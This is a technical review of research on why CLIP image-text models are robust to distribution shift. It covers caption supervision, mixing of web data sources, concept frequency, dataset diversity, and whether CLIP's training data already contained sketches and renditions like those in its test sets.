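Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute the conclusion in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They prove, in a simplified setting, that training with a contrastive loss on detailed captions can make a model more robust than training on labels, even when the images are the same.

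Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph shows a cow. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else. Each image has two features. The core feature, z_core, describes the animal and equals y plus random variation with variance σ², because cows look different from one another. The spurious feature, z_spu, describes the background and is close to +1 for grass and −1 for anything else. In a fraction p of the training photographs, where p is close to 1, cows stand on grass and other things don't. In the test photographs, the background is unrelated to the animal.

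A classifier trained on labels relies on the background because it is the steadier signal. Xue and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that such a classifier correctly classifies at most two thirds of the test photographs, and at most one third of those with a misleading background.

With contrastive training, the similarity between an image and a caption depends on how strongly each image feature varies together with each caption feature in the training data. If the captions describe everything in the picture, the score of an image for "cow" is approximately

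score = (1 + σ²) · z_core + (2p − 1) · z_spu,

and the model answers "cow" if the score is positive. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, this becomes 2 · z_core + z_spu. For a cow on grass, z_spu is 1, so the model is right whenever z_core is above −0.5, which happens 93% of the time. For a cow in a car park, z_spu is −1, so z_core has to be above 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. The average is 81%, and no model could get more than 85% on this task.

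The intuition is that the contrastive loss forces the model to tell one cow's caption from another's. The details of each animal help with that, while grass that looks the same in every picture doesn't.

This only works if the captions describe the individual cow. If every caption is just "cow", the model gives the animal feature no more weight than the background, and the score becomes z_core + z_spu. The model is then right about cows in car parks only half the time. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

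The theorems assume linear encoders and a simplified loss, and the experiments on real photographs are small. Xue and colleagues trained a small network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using two public sets of captioned images. The caption-trained versions had higher effective robustness than the label-trained ones but were less accurate on ID data, so OOD accuracy was about the same and relative robustness was close to zero. They expect a clearer advantage with more data but didn't test this. Robustness fell when they replaced the captions with plain labels, which agrees with the theory.

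How much this contradicts Fang and colleagues depends on the captions. Both of their main experiments used text from Flickr, and a title like "A Phone Call at Night" doesn't describe what the phone looks like. The theory predicts little benefit from captions like that, so the ImageNet-Captions result is compatible with the theory. The two papers still disagree about whether CLIP's own captions contributed to its robustness. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check how detailed those captions were.

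### Tests with more accurate models

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, objected to the use of weak models, arguing that a trend found at low accuracy may not hold at high accuracy once the loss function changes. Training an accurate caption model for all 1,000 ImageNet categories takes a huge amount of data, so they used only 100. Their dataset, CaptionNet, combines captioned ImageNet photographs, more than 50,000 newly labelled images, and pictures from three other collections, including LAION and YFCC. LAION and YFCC have no category labels, so they assigned labels by searching captions for category names, as Fang and colleagues had.

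The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 networks. The first number in each pair is ID accuracy, and the second is average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Training images | Trained on captions | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet part (124,000) | 57.4 / 21.7 | 80.1 / 33.3 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION parts (713,000) | 53.0 / 29.6 | 83.3 / 54.6 |
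| ImageNet part plus YFCC images of all 1,000 categories (4.1 million) | 69.8 / 32.7 | 55.3 / 17.9 |

For the smaller, cleaner sets, training on labels worked much better than training on captions. Captions worked better when most of the images had unreliable labels and showed categories that weren't in the test. In both cases the method that was more accurate without shift was also more accurate under shift, so we can't tell from these results whether either adds effective robustness.

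Feuer and colleagues also compared the two methods across a range of accuracies. Label-trained networks were sometimes more robust than CLIP when the images came from LAION or from Conceptual 12M, another web collection, but always less robust on YFCC. The YFCC result seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' SimCLR experiment, in which word matching did as well as CLIP. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues' network had first learned from all 14.8 million YFCC images, while a network trained only on matched labels never sees the images without a match.

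The same paper has one of the cleanest comparisons of datasets. A CLIP model trained on 13.7 million LAION images gets 74.1% on the 100 categories, and one trained on 14.8 million YFCC images gets 75.1%. On the shifted sets, the LAION model averages 52.3% and the YFCC model averages 42.7%. The method and ID accuracy are nearly the same, so the LAION model's lead of about 10 points, despite its smaller dataset, supports Fang and colleagues' main claim.

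Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, 2023) extended the work on label-trained models with JANuS, a dataset with the same four sources. They report that a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images is about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Training on captions gave no robustness advantage at any scale they tried. The comparison favours labels in one respect, because the team chose training images for the 100 test categories, while CLIP's training images covered a much wider range. Still, the result shows that a model can reach this level of robustness on a small set of categories without captions or hundreds of millions of images.

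The table compares two network designs trained with labels on JANuS, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. Vision transformers are a newer type of network, and the most accurate CLIP models use them. The numbers are again ID accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted sets.

| Training set | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet part of JANuS (0.12 million) | 87.0 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 25.6 |
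| Standard ImageNet (1.2 million) | 95.6 / 50.5 | 94.2 / 47.4 |
| JANuS (1.2 million) | 90.8 / 65.5 | 82.3 / 46.4 |
| JANuS plus YFCC images (2.4 million) | 92.7 / 70.2 | 87.8 / 57.6 |

The two designs have similar ID and OOD accuracy when trained on standard ImageNet. The training set makes a much larger difference. The ResNet-50 trained on JANuS is 4.8 points less accurate on ID data than the one trained on standard ImageNet, but 15 points more accurate on the shifted sets.

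Feuer and colleagues conclude that network design can strongly affect robustness. Their main example is VOLO, a recent transformer that averages 59.4% on the shifted test sets after training on ImageNet alone. VGG-16, a network from 2014, averages 26.6%. But VOLO is also 14 points more accurate on ImageNet, and the average includes ImageNet-A, where scores rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Higher ImageNet accuracy could therefore explain much of the difference.

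### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again compared training with captions to training on images alone, this time using DINO as the image-only method. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images with the same network architecture, then fitted a linear classifier to each using labelled data. CLIP got 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO got 66.4% and 53.5%. They interpreted this as agreeing with the earlier finding that captions don't add robustness. Ludwig Schmidt is a co-author of both this paper and Fang and colleagues' paper.

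This is weaker support than it seems, because neither model shows the gain that the experiment is meant to explain. Both are almost exactly on the rough ImageNetV2 baseline from the previous section, which predicts 53.0% for an ordinary model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy and 53.6% for one with DINO's. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet labels reduces effective robustness, so any difference between the two training methods may have disappeared at that step. The captions did help with fine distinctions, where CLIP was 20.6 points better than DINO at telling car models apart and 9.3 points better on bird species.

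*AspectCLIP* (2026) adds a term to CLIP's training objective to account for the many ways a caption can describe the same image. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but higher OOD accuracy alone doesn't show that the new objective improves effective robustness.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the training images directly, which Fang and colleagues had not done. They compared CLIP models trained on photographs with models trained on a similar total number of images that mixed photographs with other styles, such as paintings and clip art. On a test of sketches, a model that had seen almost only photographs got 19.5%, while one that had also seen the other styles, but no sketches from the added collection, got 30.1%.

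Kempf and colleagues then repeated the experiment with classifiers trained on labels. These also became more robust as the training images became more varied, which is further evidence that the effect doesn't depend on captions. But the CLIP models were consistently more robust than the classifiers, unlike in the ImageNet-Captions experiment. Citing Xue and colleagues among others, they suggest that richer captions may be the reason, but they didn't test this. They wrote the captions for pictures in other styles from templates such as "a sketch of a dog", so any richness must come from the text that accompanied the photographs. However, the templates often name the picture's style, which category labels never do, and this may have helped CLIP to separate what an object is from how someone drew it.

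## Does more training data help, or only different data?

Fang and colleagues cited experiments on random subsets of training data as evidence against dataset size as a driver of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, with similar tests on satellite photographs and other data. Training on smaller subsets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

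Removing whole categories from the training data did not change effective robustness either, though it did affect accuracy. Taori and colleagues trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 ImageNet categories and tested them all on the same 125.

These experiments don't settle the case of web data, because people who enlarge a web dataset often add new websites, years or languages, which bring new kinds of images. Even adding images at random from the same sources could help a model learn rare kinds of images. If one web image in a million is a sketch of a lighthouse, a set of 15 million images has about 15 of them and a set of 400 million has about 400. A model might learn something from 400 sketches that it can't learn from 15. Taori and colleagues also raised the possibility that size improves robustness only once a model is close to its maximum ID accuracy. Subsets of ImageNet are too small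 to test this.

The evidence from web data so far suggests that size alone does little. OpenCLIP's developers noted that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share the effective robustness trend of OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites this to justify its small-scale experiments. It also reports that BASIC was trained on 6.6 billion images, about 16 times as many as CLIP. Yet BASIC's lead over the rough ImageNetV2 baseline is no larger than CLIP's on the logit scale.

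### Six web sources compared

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with the same image encoder, a ResNet-50, on six public sources.

| Source | Origin of the images | Pairs (millions) | Test sets where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 | None |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | 15 | ImageNet-R (shared) |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 | ImageNet-R (shared) |
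| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | A stock image site | 15 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (shared) |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 | None |

On ImageNetV2, all six data sources gave the same trend. On the other test sets the trends differed widely, and no source gave the most robustness on all of them. Careful curation did not guarantee more robustness, since Wikipedia's images did no better than minimally filtered sources.

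The team then mixed sources, hoping to combine their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same trend as the smaller mixture. When the team changed the proportions, the trend moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained models gave the same trend as training a single model on the mixture, so a developer can estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the combined data.

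Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing data sources dilutes the robustness of the best one, but which source is best depends on the test set. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may still prefer a mixture, because it does better than the worst source on each test set. The conclusion also applies only to effective robustness. More data usually raises both ID and OOD accuracy, even when effective robustness doesn't change.

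### Why mixing dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues explain dilution with a simple model of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each training example is a list of d numbers,

x = y · θ + (‖θ‖/ρ) · z,

where θ is the direction that separates the classes in this source, z is random noise, and ρ is the ratio of signal to noise. The simplest training method averages y · x over all the examples. The result is θ plus some leftover noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. To classify a new example, the model checks which side of this direction it falls on.

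Each test set has its own direction and its own ratio, θ₁ and ρ₁ for the ID set and θ₂ and ρ₂ for the OOD set. After the probit transform, the model's accuracy on a test set is approximately

K · cos(θ_test, θ) · ρ_test.

The cosine is 1 if the training and test directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. K depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training algorithm, and it is the same for both test sets. It therefore cancels when we divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy, which leaves the slope of the trend line:

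slope = ( cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ ) / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ ).

More data from the same source increases K and moves the model up the line. Data from a new source can change θ, which changes the line. A slope of 1 means the model loses no accuracy under the shift.

Training on a mixture of two sources averages their directions, weighted by the number of examples from each. Suppose the test sets are equally noisy, source A's direction has an overlap of 1.0 with the ID direction and 0.5 with the OOD direction, and source B's overlaps are 1.0 and 0.9. The slopes are then 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. An equal mixture has overlaps of 1.0 and 0.7, so its slope is 0.7. At 84% ID accuracy, these slopes give OOD accuracies of 69% for A, 82% for B and 76% for the mixture.

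The same reasoning implies that discarding data can help. The LAION team used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each image matched its caption, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, filtering with a more robust model improves the slope. They didn't check whether CLIP has a better slope than a model trained on the unfiltered web data.

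The theory's weak point is that it assumes a linear classifier, which has only one direction and so has to compromise between sources. A large neural network could learn to treat sketches and photographs differently. The CLIP models in the experiments still showed dilution, but they were small and trained on at most 30 million pairs.

### How often a concept has to appear

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in pretraining datasets. The concepts, mostly objects and scenes, came from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they searched the captions for its name, used an image-tagging model to find pictures of it, and counted the image-caption pairs where both matched.

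They then compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models on each concept. Average accuracy rose along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(count).

Every tenfold increase in the number of examples therefore adds b percentage points of accuracy. If b were 8 and a concept with 100 examples had 30% accuracy, 1,000 examples would give 38% and 10,000 would give 46%. The first 8-point gain would take 900 more examples and the second 9,000. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

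Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contain near copies of the test images. Researchers tested this by removing the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million and retraining. Accuracy fell, but the logarithmic relationship between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs.

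Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's "zero-shot" accuracy mostly reflects how often the test concepts appeared in training. The evidence is a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Two of their rare examples, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, are easy to confuse with similar animals whatever the training data. The plotted lines average over groups of concepts, which hides how much individual concepts vary. The study measures accuracy rather than effective robustness.

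If the curve is causal, it helps explain why enlarging a dataset at random keeps models on the same trend. Doubling the dataset this way doubles the count of every concept, which raises accuracy on each by about 0.3 · b points, so rare concepts stay as far behind common ones as before.

Over two thirds of concepts occur at almost negligible rates in the training data, and the same concepts tend to be rare in every dataset (correlations between datasets are 0.63 to 0.97). Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new test images of the 290 rarest concepts and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Larger models narrowed the gap, gaining about 1.58 points on the rare concepts for each point gained on ImageNet.

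*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports similar failures within ImageNet. CLIP models with 60% to 80% overall accuracy fall below 10% on more than ten categories, such as the night snake. In the same paper, a simple classifier trained on a small, balanced set of images retrieved from the pretraining data beat the previous best zero-shot method with 10,000 times less training time. The images needed to improve were already in the pretraining data, so some of the failure comes from how unevenly those data cover the concepts.

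### How CLIP copes with uneven data

CLIP is less sensitive to imbalance in its training data than an ordinary classifier. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, measured how closely a model's accuracy on each ImageNet category follows the number of training images in that category. The relationship was weaker for CLIP than for networks trained on labels, and weaker still when CLIP was trained on more data. This doesn't contradict Udandarao and colleagues, because CLIP's accuracy on a category still depends on how often that category appears in training.

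Part of the reason is CLIP's training task. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 categories at every training step, so the common ones always compete with the rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs covers about 600 categories. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of categories at each step, its bias towards common categories fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on template captions.

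With the dataset size fixed, models were also less biased when the images within each category varied more. But "robustness" in this study means resistance to imbalance, and it doesn't show that the same changes improve effective robustness.

### Four meanings of "diversity"

Many of these papers credit "diversity", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Position* (2024) analyses how the makers of 135 image and text datasets use the word, and calls for dataset makers to define and measure it. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports that papers still often leave their definition unclear. Four meanings matter for effective robustness.

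| Meaning | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| More sources | Adding Reddit images to a Flickr dataset |
| More styles | Adding paintings and clip art to photographs |
| More concepts | Adding new kinds of object, or new combinations of object and attribute |
| More even coverage | Adding images of rare concepts until they are as common as the others |

These can come apart. Nguyen and colleagues added sources and got dilution, while Kempf and colleagues added styles and got higher accuracy on sketches.

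Adding concepts to the pretraining data has had mixed results. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on different selections of images and then fine-tuned them to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used photographs from cameras in new places. With the total held at 60,000 pretraining images, using four times as many categories was no better than using four times as many images per category. Including more subtypes of each category, such as more breeds of dog, had no effect. Pretraining on inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining on animals.

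The number of pretraining images mattered more. With 5,000 images, the networks were about as robust as networks without pretraining, while 25,000 made them clearly more robust, and larger sets helped further. This doesn't conflict with the subsampling result, because Taori and colleagues shrank the dataset that defines the ID test, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues shrank an additional dataset from elsewhere. That additional data can teach the network things that the camera photographs don't show.

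Training on more concepts helps when the test requires new combinations of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on simple images that combine two properties, such as colour and shape. With four colours and four shapes, they might show 8 of the 16 combinations in training and test on the other 8. More images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on the unseen ones, but more colours and shapes, or more combinations of them, did. These accuracies are best-case results, because the team used the test set to choose which version of each network to report. They also proved that two combinations per colour and per shape are enough for perfect generalisation if the network represents an image as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. CLIP has this structure only partially.

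Web data leave out most combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur in a LAION set of 400 million image-text pairs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, are more optimistic. They tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data, and could predict its accuracy from how often each object appears on its own. They suggest balancing how often objects appear to improve coverage without adding data.

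Effective support size, the exponential of a distribution's entropy, measures how even the distribution is. Ten equally common concepts have an effective support size of 10. If one of them makes up 91% of the data and the others 1% each, it falls to about 1.6. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) finds that a higher effective support size is associated with lower error in small models trained on artificial data. But error fell on both ID and OOD data, so the models may only have moved along the trend relating ID and OOD performance.

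### Evidence from other fields

Theoretical work on language-like data suggests that variety helps when it breaks a specific shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers that must find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what came after it. If the distance between the two occurrences varies enough in training, the model learns this general rule. Otherwise, it learns to copy from a fixed position and fails on new sequences. Other kinds of variety would leave this positional shortcut intact.

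Varied training data can also have a drawback. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that choosing pretraining tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to distribution shift and how few examples a model needs to learn a new task.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a small experiment with OLMo3-32B, an open language model. The researchers continued its training on data that had earlier pushed it towards either pattern matching or generalisation, and its behaviour settled in the chosen direction. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching between the two. The researchers selected the data using the same test they used to report the result, so we don't know whether the effect carries over to other tasks.

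In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve large models pretrained on microscope images of tissue, along with two ordinary networks. They trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen model, mostly to detect tumours, and then distorted the images, for example with blur or different staining. The correlation between the number of parameters and robustness to these distortions ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets, and robustness stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters.

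In a second test, closer to a natural shift, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar images and held out whole groups, so that the test images looked unlike the training images. All the models did worse, with average drops of 0.02 to 0.23 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The correlation between parameter count and AUC was weak (0.22) and not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

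Yajnik and colleagues attribute robustness to model design and the diversity of the pretraining data, but they didn't test whether more diverse data would help. They compared finished models that differ in size, design and training data at once, and they didn't measure the diversity of any dataset. Their results are evidence that larger models aren't reliably more robust.

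## Had CLIP already seen the kinds of images it was tested on?

Researchers treat ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution because the drawings, paintings and sculptures in them look unlike ImageNet's photographs. But CLIP learned from pictures on the web, where drawings are common, so these test sets may be unfamiliar only to the older models that CLIP beat. In that case, CLIP's high scores would be poor evidence of how it handles kinds of images missing from its training data.

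CLIP's training data could have given it an advantage in two ways. The data could contain copies or near copies of the test images, which is called sample contamination, or other images of the same kind or style, which is called domain contamination. For example, if a test includes one artist's sketch of a lighthouse, having that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, and having other artists' sketches is domain contamination.

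Two studies from Tübingen, which share five authors, tested these explanations and came to nearly opposite conclusions about CLIP.

### How close the training data come to the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied LAION-400M, since OpenAI keeps CLIP's own training data private. They needed a number for how much two pictures resemble each other in content and style, and used the cosine similarity between their embeddings from a CLIP image encoder. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

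s(t, D) = max over x in D of cos( f(t), f(x) ),

where f is the encoder. In words, it is the similarity between the test image and whichever training image resembles it most. A value of 1 means that the training set contains a copy.

The team counted a test image as having a near copy if some training image lay within 0.05 of it in the embedding space.

| Test set | Images | With a near copy in ImageNet's training set | With a near copy in LAION-400M |
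|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test images | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

About 3.1% of the sketches have a near copy in LAION-400M. For ordinary photographs, the contamination instead favors models trained on ImageNet, because 2.7% of ImageNet's test images have a near copy in its training set.

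Copies were associated with higher accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training set, and 35% of those whose nearest training image had a similarity of about 0.38. But copies are too rare to explain much of the overall score. Even if removing them made the model get every duplicated sketch wrong, its accuracy on the whole set would fall by only about 2 points.

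The broader relationship between similarity and accuracy could matter more, but it is only a correlation. Sketches with many lookalikes on the web may simply show common objects that are easy to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images from the training set and retrained CLIP. To reduce the compute this required, they first removed duplicates within LAION, which halved it to 199 million images and lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the sketches by less than one point.

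They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million more images in three ways. Removing the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that test set much faster than removing images at random. Removing the least similar ones hardly lowered accuracy until about 100 million were gone. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to the six test sets averaged 50.7% accuracy on them, compared with 51.1% for one trained on all of LAION-400M.

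The training images most similar to ImageNet's test sets help with ImageNet-like tests, but they are not better for every purpose. Removing them raised the retrained models' accuracy in several cases on two digit tests, MNIST and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers).

### Pruning LAION to match ImageNet

In their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how well CLIP would do if its training images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the test image was higher. If the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, for example, they would delete every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch.

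They also added ImageNet's 1.2 million training images to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a dog". As a result, each test image was as similar to its closest match in the pruned set as to its closest match in ImageNet.

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, and pruning against ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million. Pruning against each of the other four test sets removed fewer than 400,000, so LAION was hardly closer to them than ImageNet was. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on the main versions.

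| Training set | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION without duplicates | 62.1 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 21.7 | 72.6 | 48.6 |
| The same plus ImageNet | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| Pruned against all six sets | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

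Pruning against the sketches lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the sketches and 3.5 points on ImageNet-R. Pruning against ImageNet-R lowered it by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and 3.3 points on the sketches. Each pruning hurt both sets because they share some styles. Accuracy on the other four test sets changed by about one point or less. Models trained on ImageNet that get 68.3% on it would be expected to get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the model trained on data pruned against the sketches got 44.8%. Its effective robustness there is about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning, so the images that resemble the sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet account for only about 5 of the 36 points.

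Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images can't explain most of CLIP's performance. They suggested that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied dataset.

The method limits how similar the nearest training image can be, but not how many fairly similar images remain. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to an ImageNet-Sketch image was more than 90% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model might learn as much about sketches from millions of moderately similar drawings as from a few close matches.

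The team also pointed out that pruning around a sketch of a dog removes other sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, and CLIP might combine what it learned from those with what it knows about dogs from photographs. They did not try to remove all sketches because that would take a nearly perfect classifier for the style, and it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug should count as a sketch.

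The similarity measure also comes from CLIP itself. The team repeated the measurement with a larger CLIP model and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the two sets of similarities, but both models could miss the same kinds of resemblance.

### Separating photographs from renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style from the training data. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. Images that preserved fine texture counted as photographs, even if they were blurry and had a watermark, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, visible tattoos and images consisting mainly of text counted as ambiguous. Two other authors relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93%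 of them.

The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and chose one to detect photographs and another to detect renditions, both adapted from a large CLIP model. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted belonged to the right group. At thresholds this strict, the photograph classifier accepted only 41% of the validation photographs, and the rendition classifier accepted only 35% of the renditions.

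With these thresholds, renditions make up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION set, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With the classifiers' default thresholds, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%.

The team also ran the classifiers on the 2023 study's training set that had been pruned against all six test sets. At least 6.4% of its images, about 12 million, were still renditions. Three quarters of the clearly identifiable renditions in LAION had therefore survived the pruning and were in the data used to retrain CLIP.

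The test sets were mixed too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled by hand, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. DomainNet is a collection of pictures of 345 categories in six styles, and 111 of 1,000 images from its supposedly real set were renditions. The team ran the same classifiers over the test sets and kept only the clear cases, which left 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R and 34,564 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch.

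From the training data they built two new sets. LAION-Natural has 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition has 16 million renditions.

### Training CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) trained the same small CLIP vision transformer on four training sets of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural, two were LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million of its photographs replaced by renditions, and the fourth was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

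| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs was slightly more accurate than the others on photographs but less than half as accurate on renditions. It scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about 4 points higher than on the cleaned versions, because the originals included photographs and unclear cases.

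To see whether dataset size matters, the team divided each photograph-trained model's accuracy by that of a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. This ratio, which they call relative corrected OOD accuracy, was around 1 or above on photograph tests and around 0.4 on most rendition tests, and it stayed nearly constant between 4 million and 57 million training images. By comparison, the 2023 model pruned against all six test sets has a ratio of 0.88 on sketches and 0.93 on ImageNet-R.

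CLIP models trained only on photographs also had much lower effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than those trained on ordinary LAION samples, and were much closer to ImageNet-trained networks. The few renditions in ImageNet don't distort this comparison. ResNet-50s trained on about a million clear photographs from ImageNet showed no significant difference from ResNet-50s trained on a random ImageNet sample of similar size.

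These results narrow Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's gain came from the kinds of images it was trained on. For renditions, much of the gain came from renditions in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) write that this result directly challenges the conclusion of their earlier study. The new evidence is better on this point because it removes the style from the training data, not just the closest lookalikes. The two studies' measurements are compatible, since the millions of less similar drawings matter much more than the close lookalikes, which matter a little.

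Where a model's skill came from matters for predicting how it will handle kinds of images that the web doesn't contain. CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch now look like weak evidence for such predictions. The source of the skill doesn't matter to someone who only wants a classifier that works on sketches.

### How much transfer is left

The photograph-trained model still got 17.8% of renditions right, when random guessing would get less than 1%, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings. Part of that score may come from renditions that the filter missed, since a precision of 98% would let in about a million images that aren't clear photographs. If so, the score overstates the transfer.

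Other features of the experiment may have made transfer look smaller than it is. LAION-Natural contains only the clearest photographs, so it excludes pictures that mix the two styles, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) expect that such images would help a model connect the styles, but did not test this. They also did not control which objects appear in each set. If some objects appear on the web mostly as drawings, removing the drawings also removes most examples of those objects, and the model would do badly on them partly because it had rarely seen them in any style.

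In Kempf and colleagues' 2025 experiment, paintings and clip art in the training data improved CLIP's accuracy on sketches even without added sketches, which suggests that transfer is easier between related styles. Whether CLIP can generalise to a new domain therefore depends on how broadly we define the domain. Although that model had seen few sketches, it had already seen flat colours and outlines.

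### Mixing photographs and renditions

The team also used the two clean datasets to vary the share of renditions directly. Replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions lowered the model's score on photographs by 0.7 points and raised its score on renditions by 23 points. The model trained on the random LAION sample scored nearly as well on renditions, even though the sample contained fewer of them. By the classifiers' estimates it had between 4.5 and 7.9 million, although it also had many ambiguous images.

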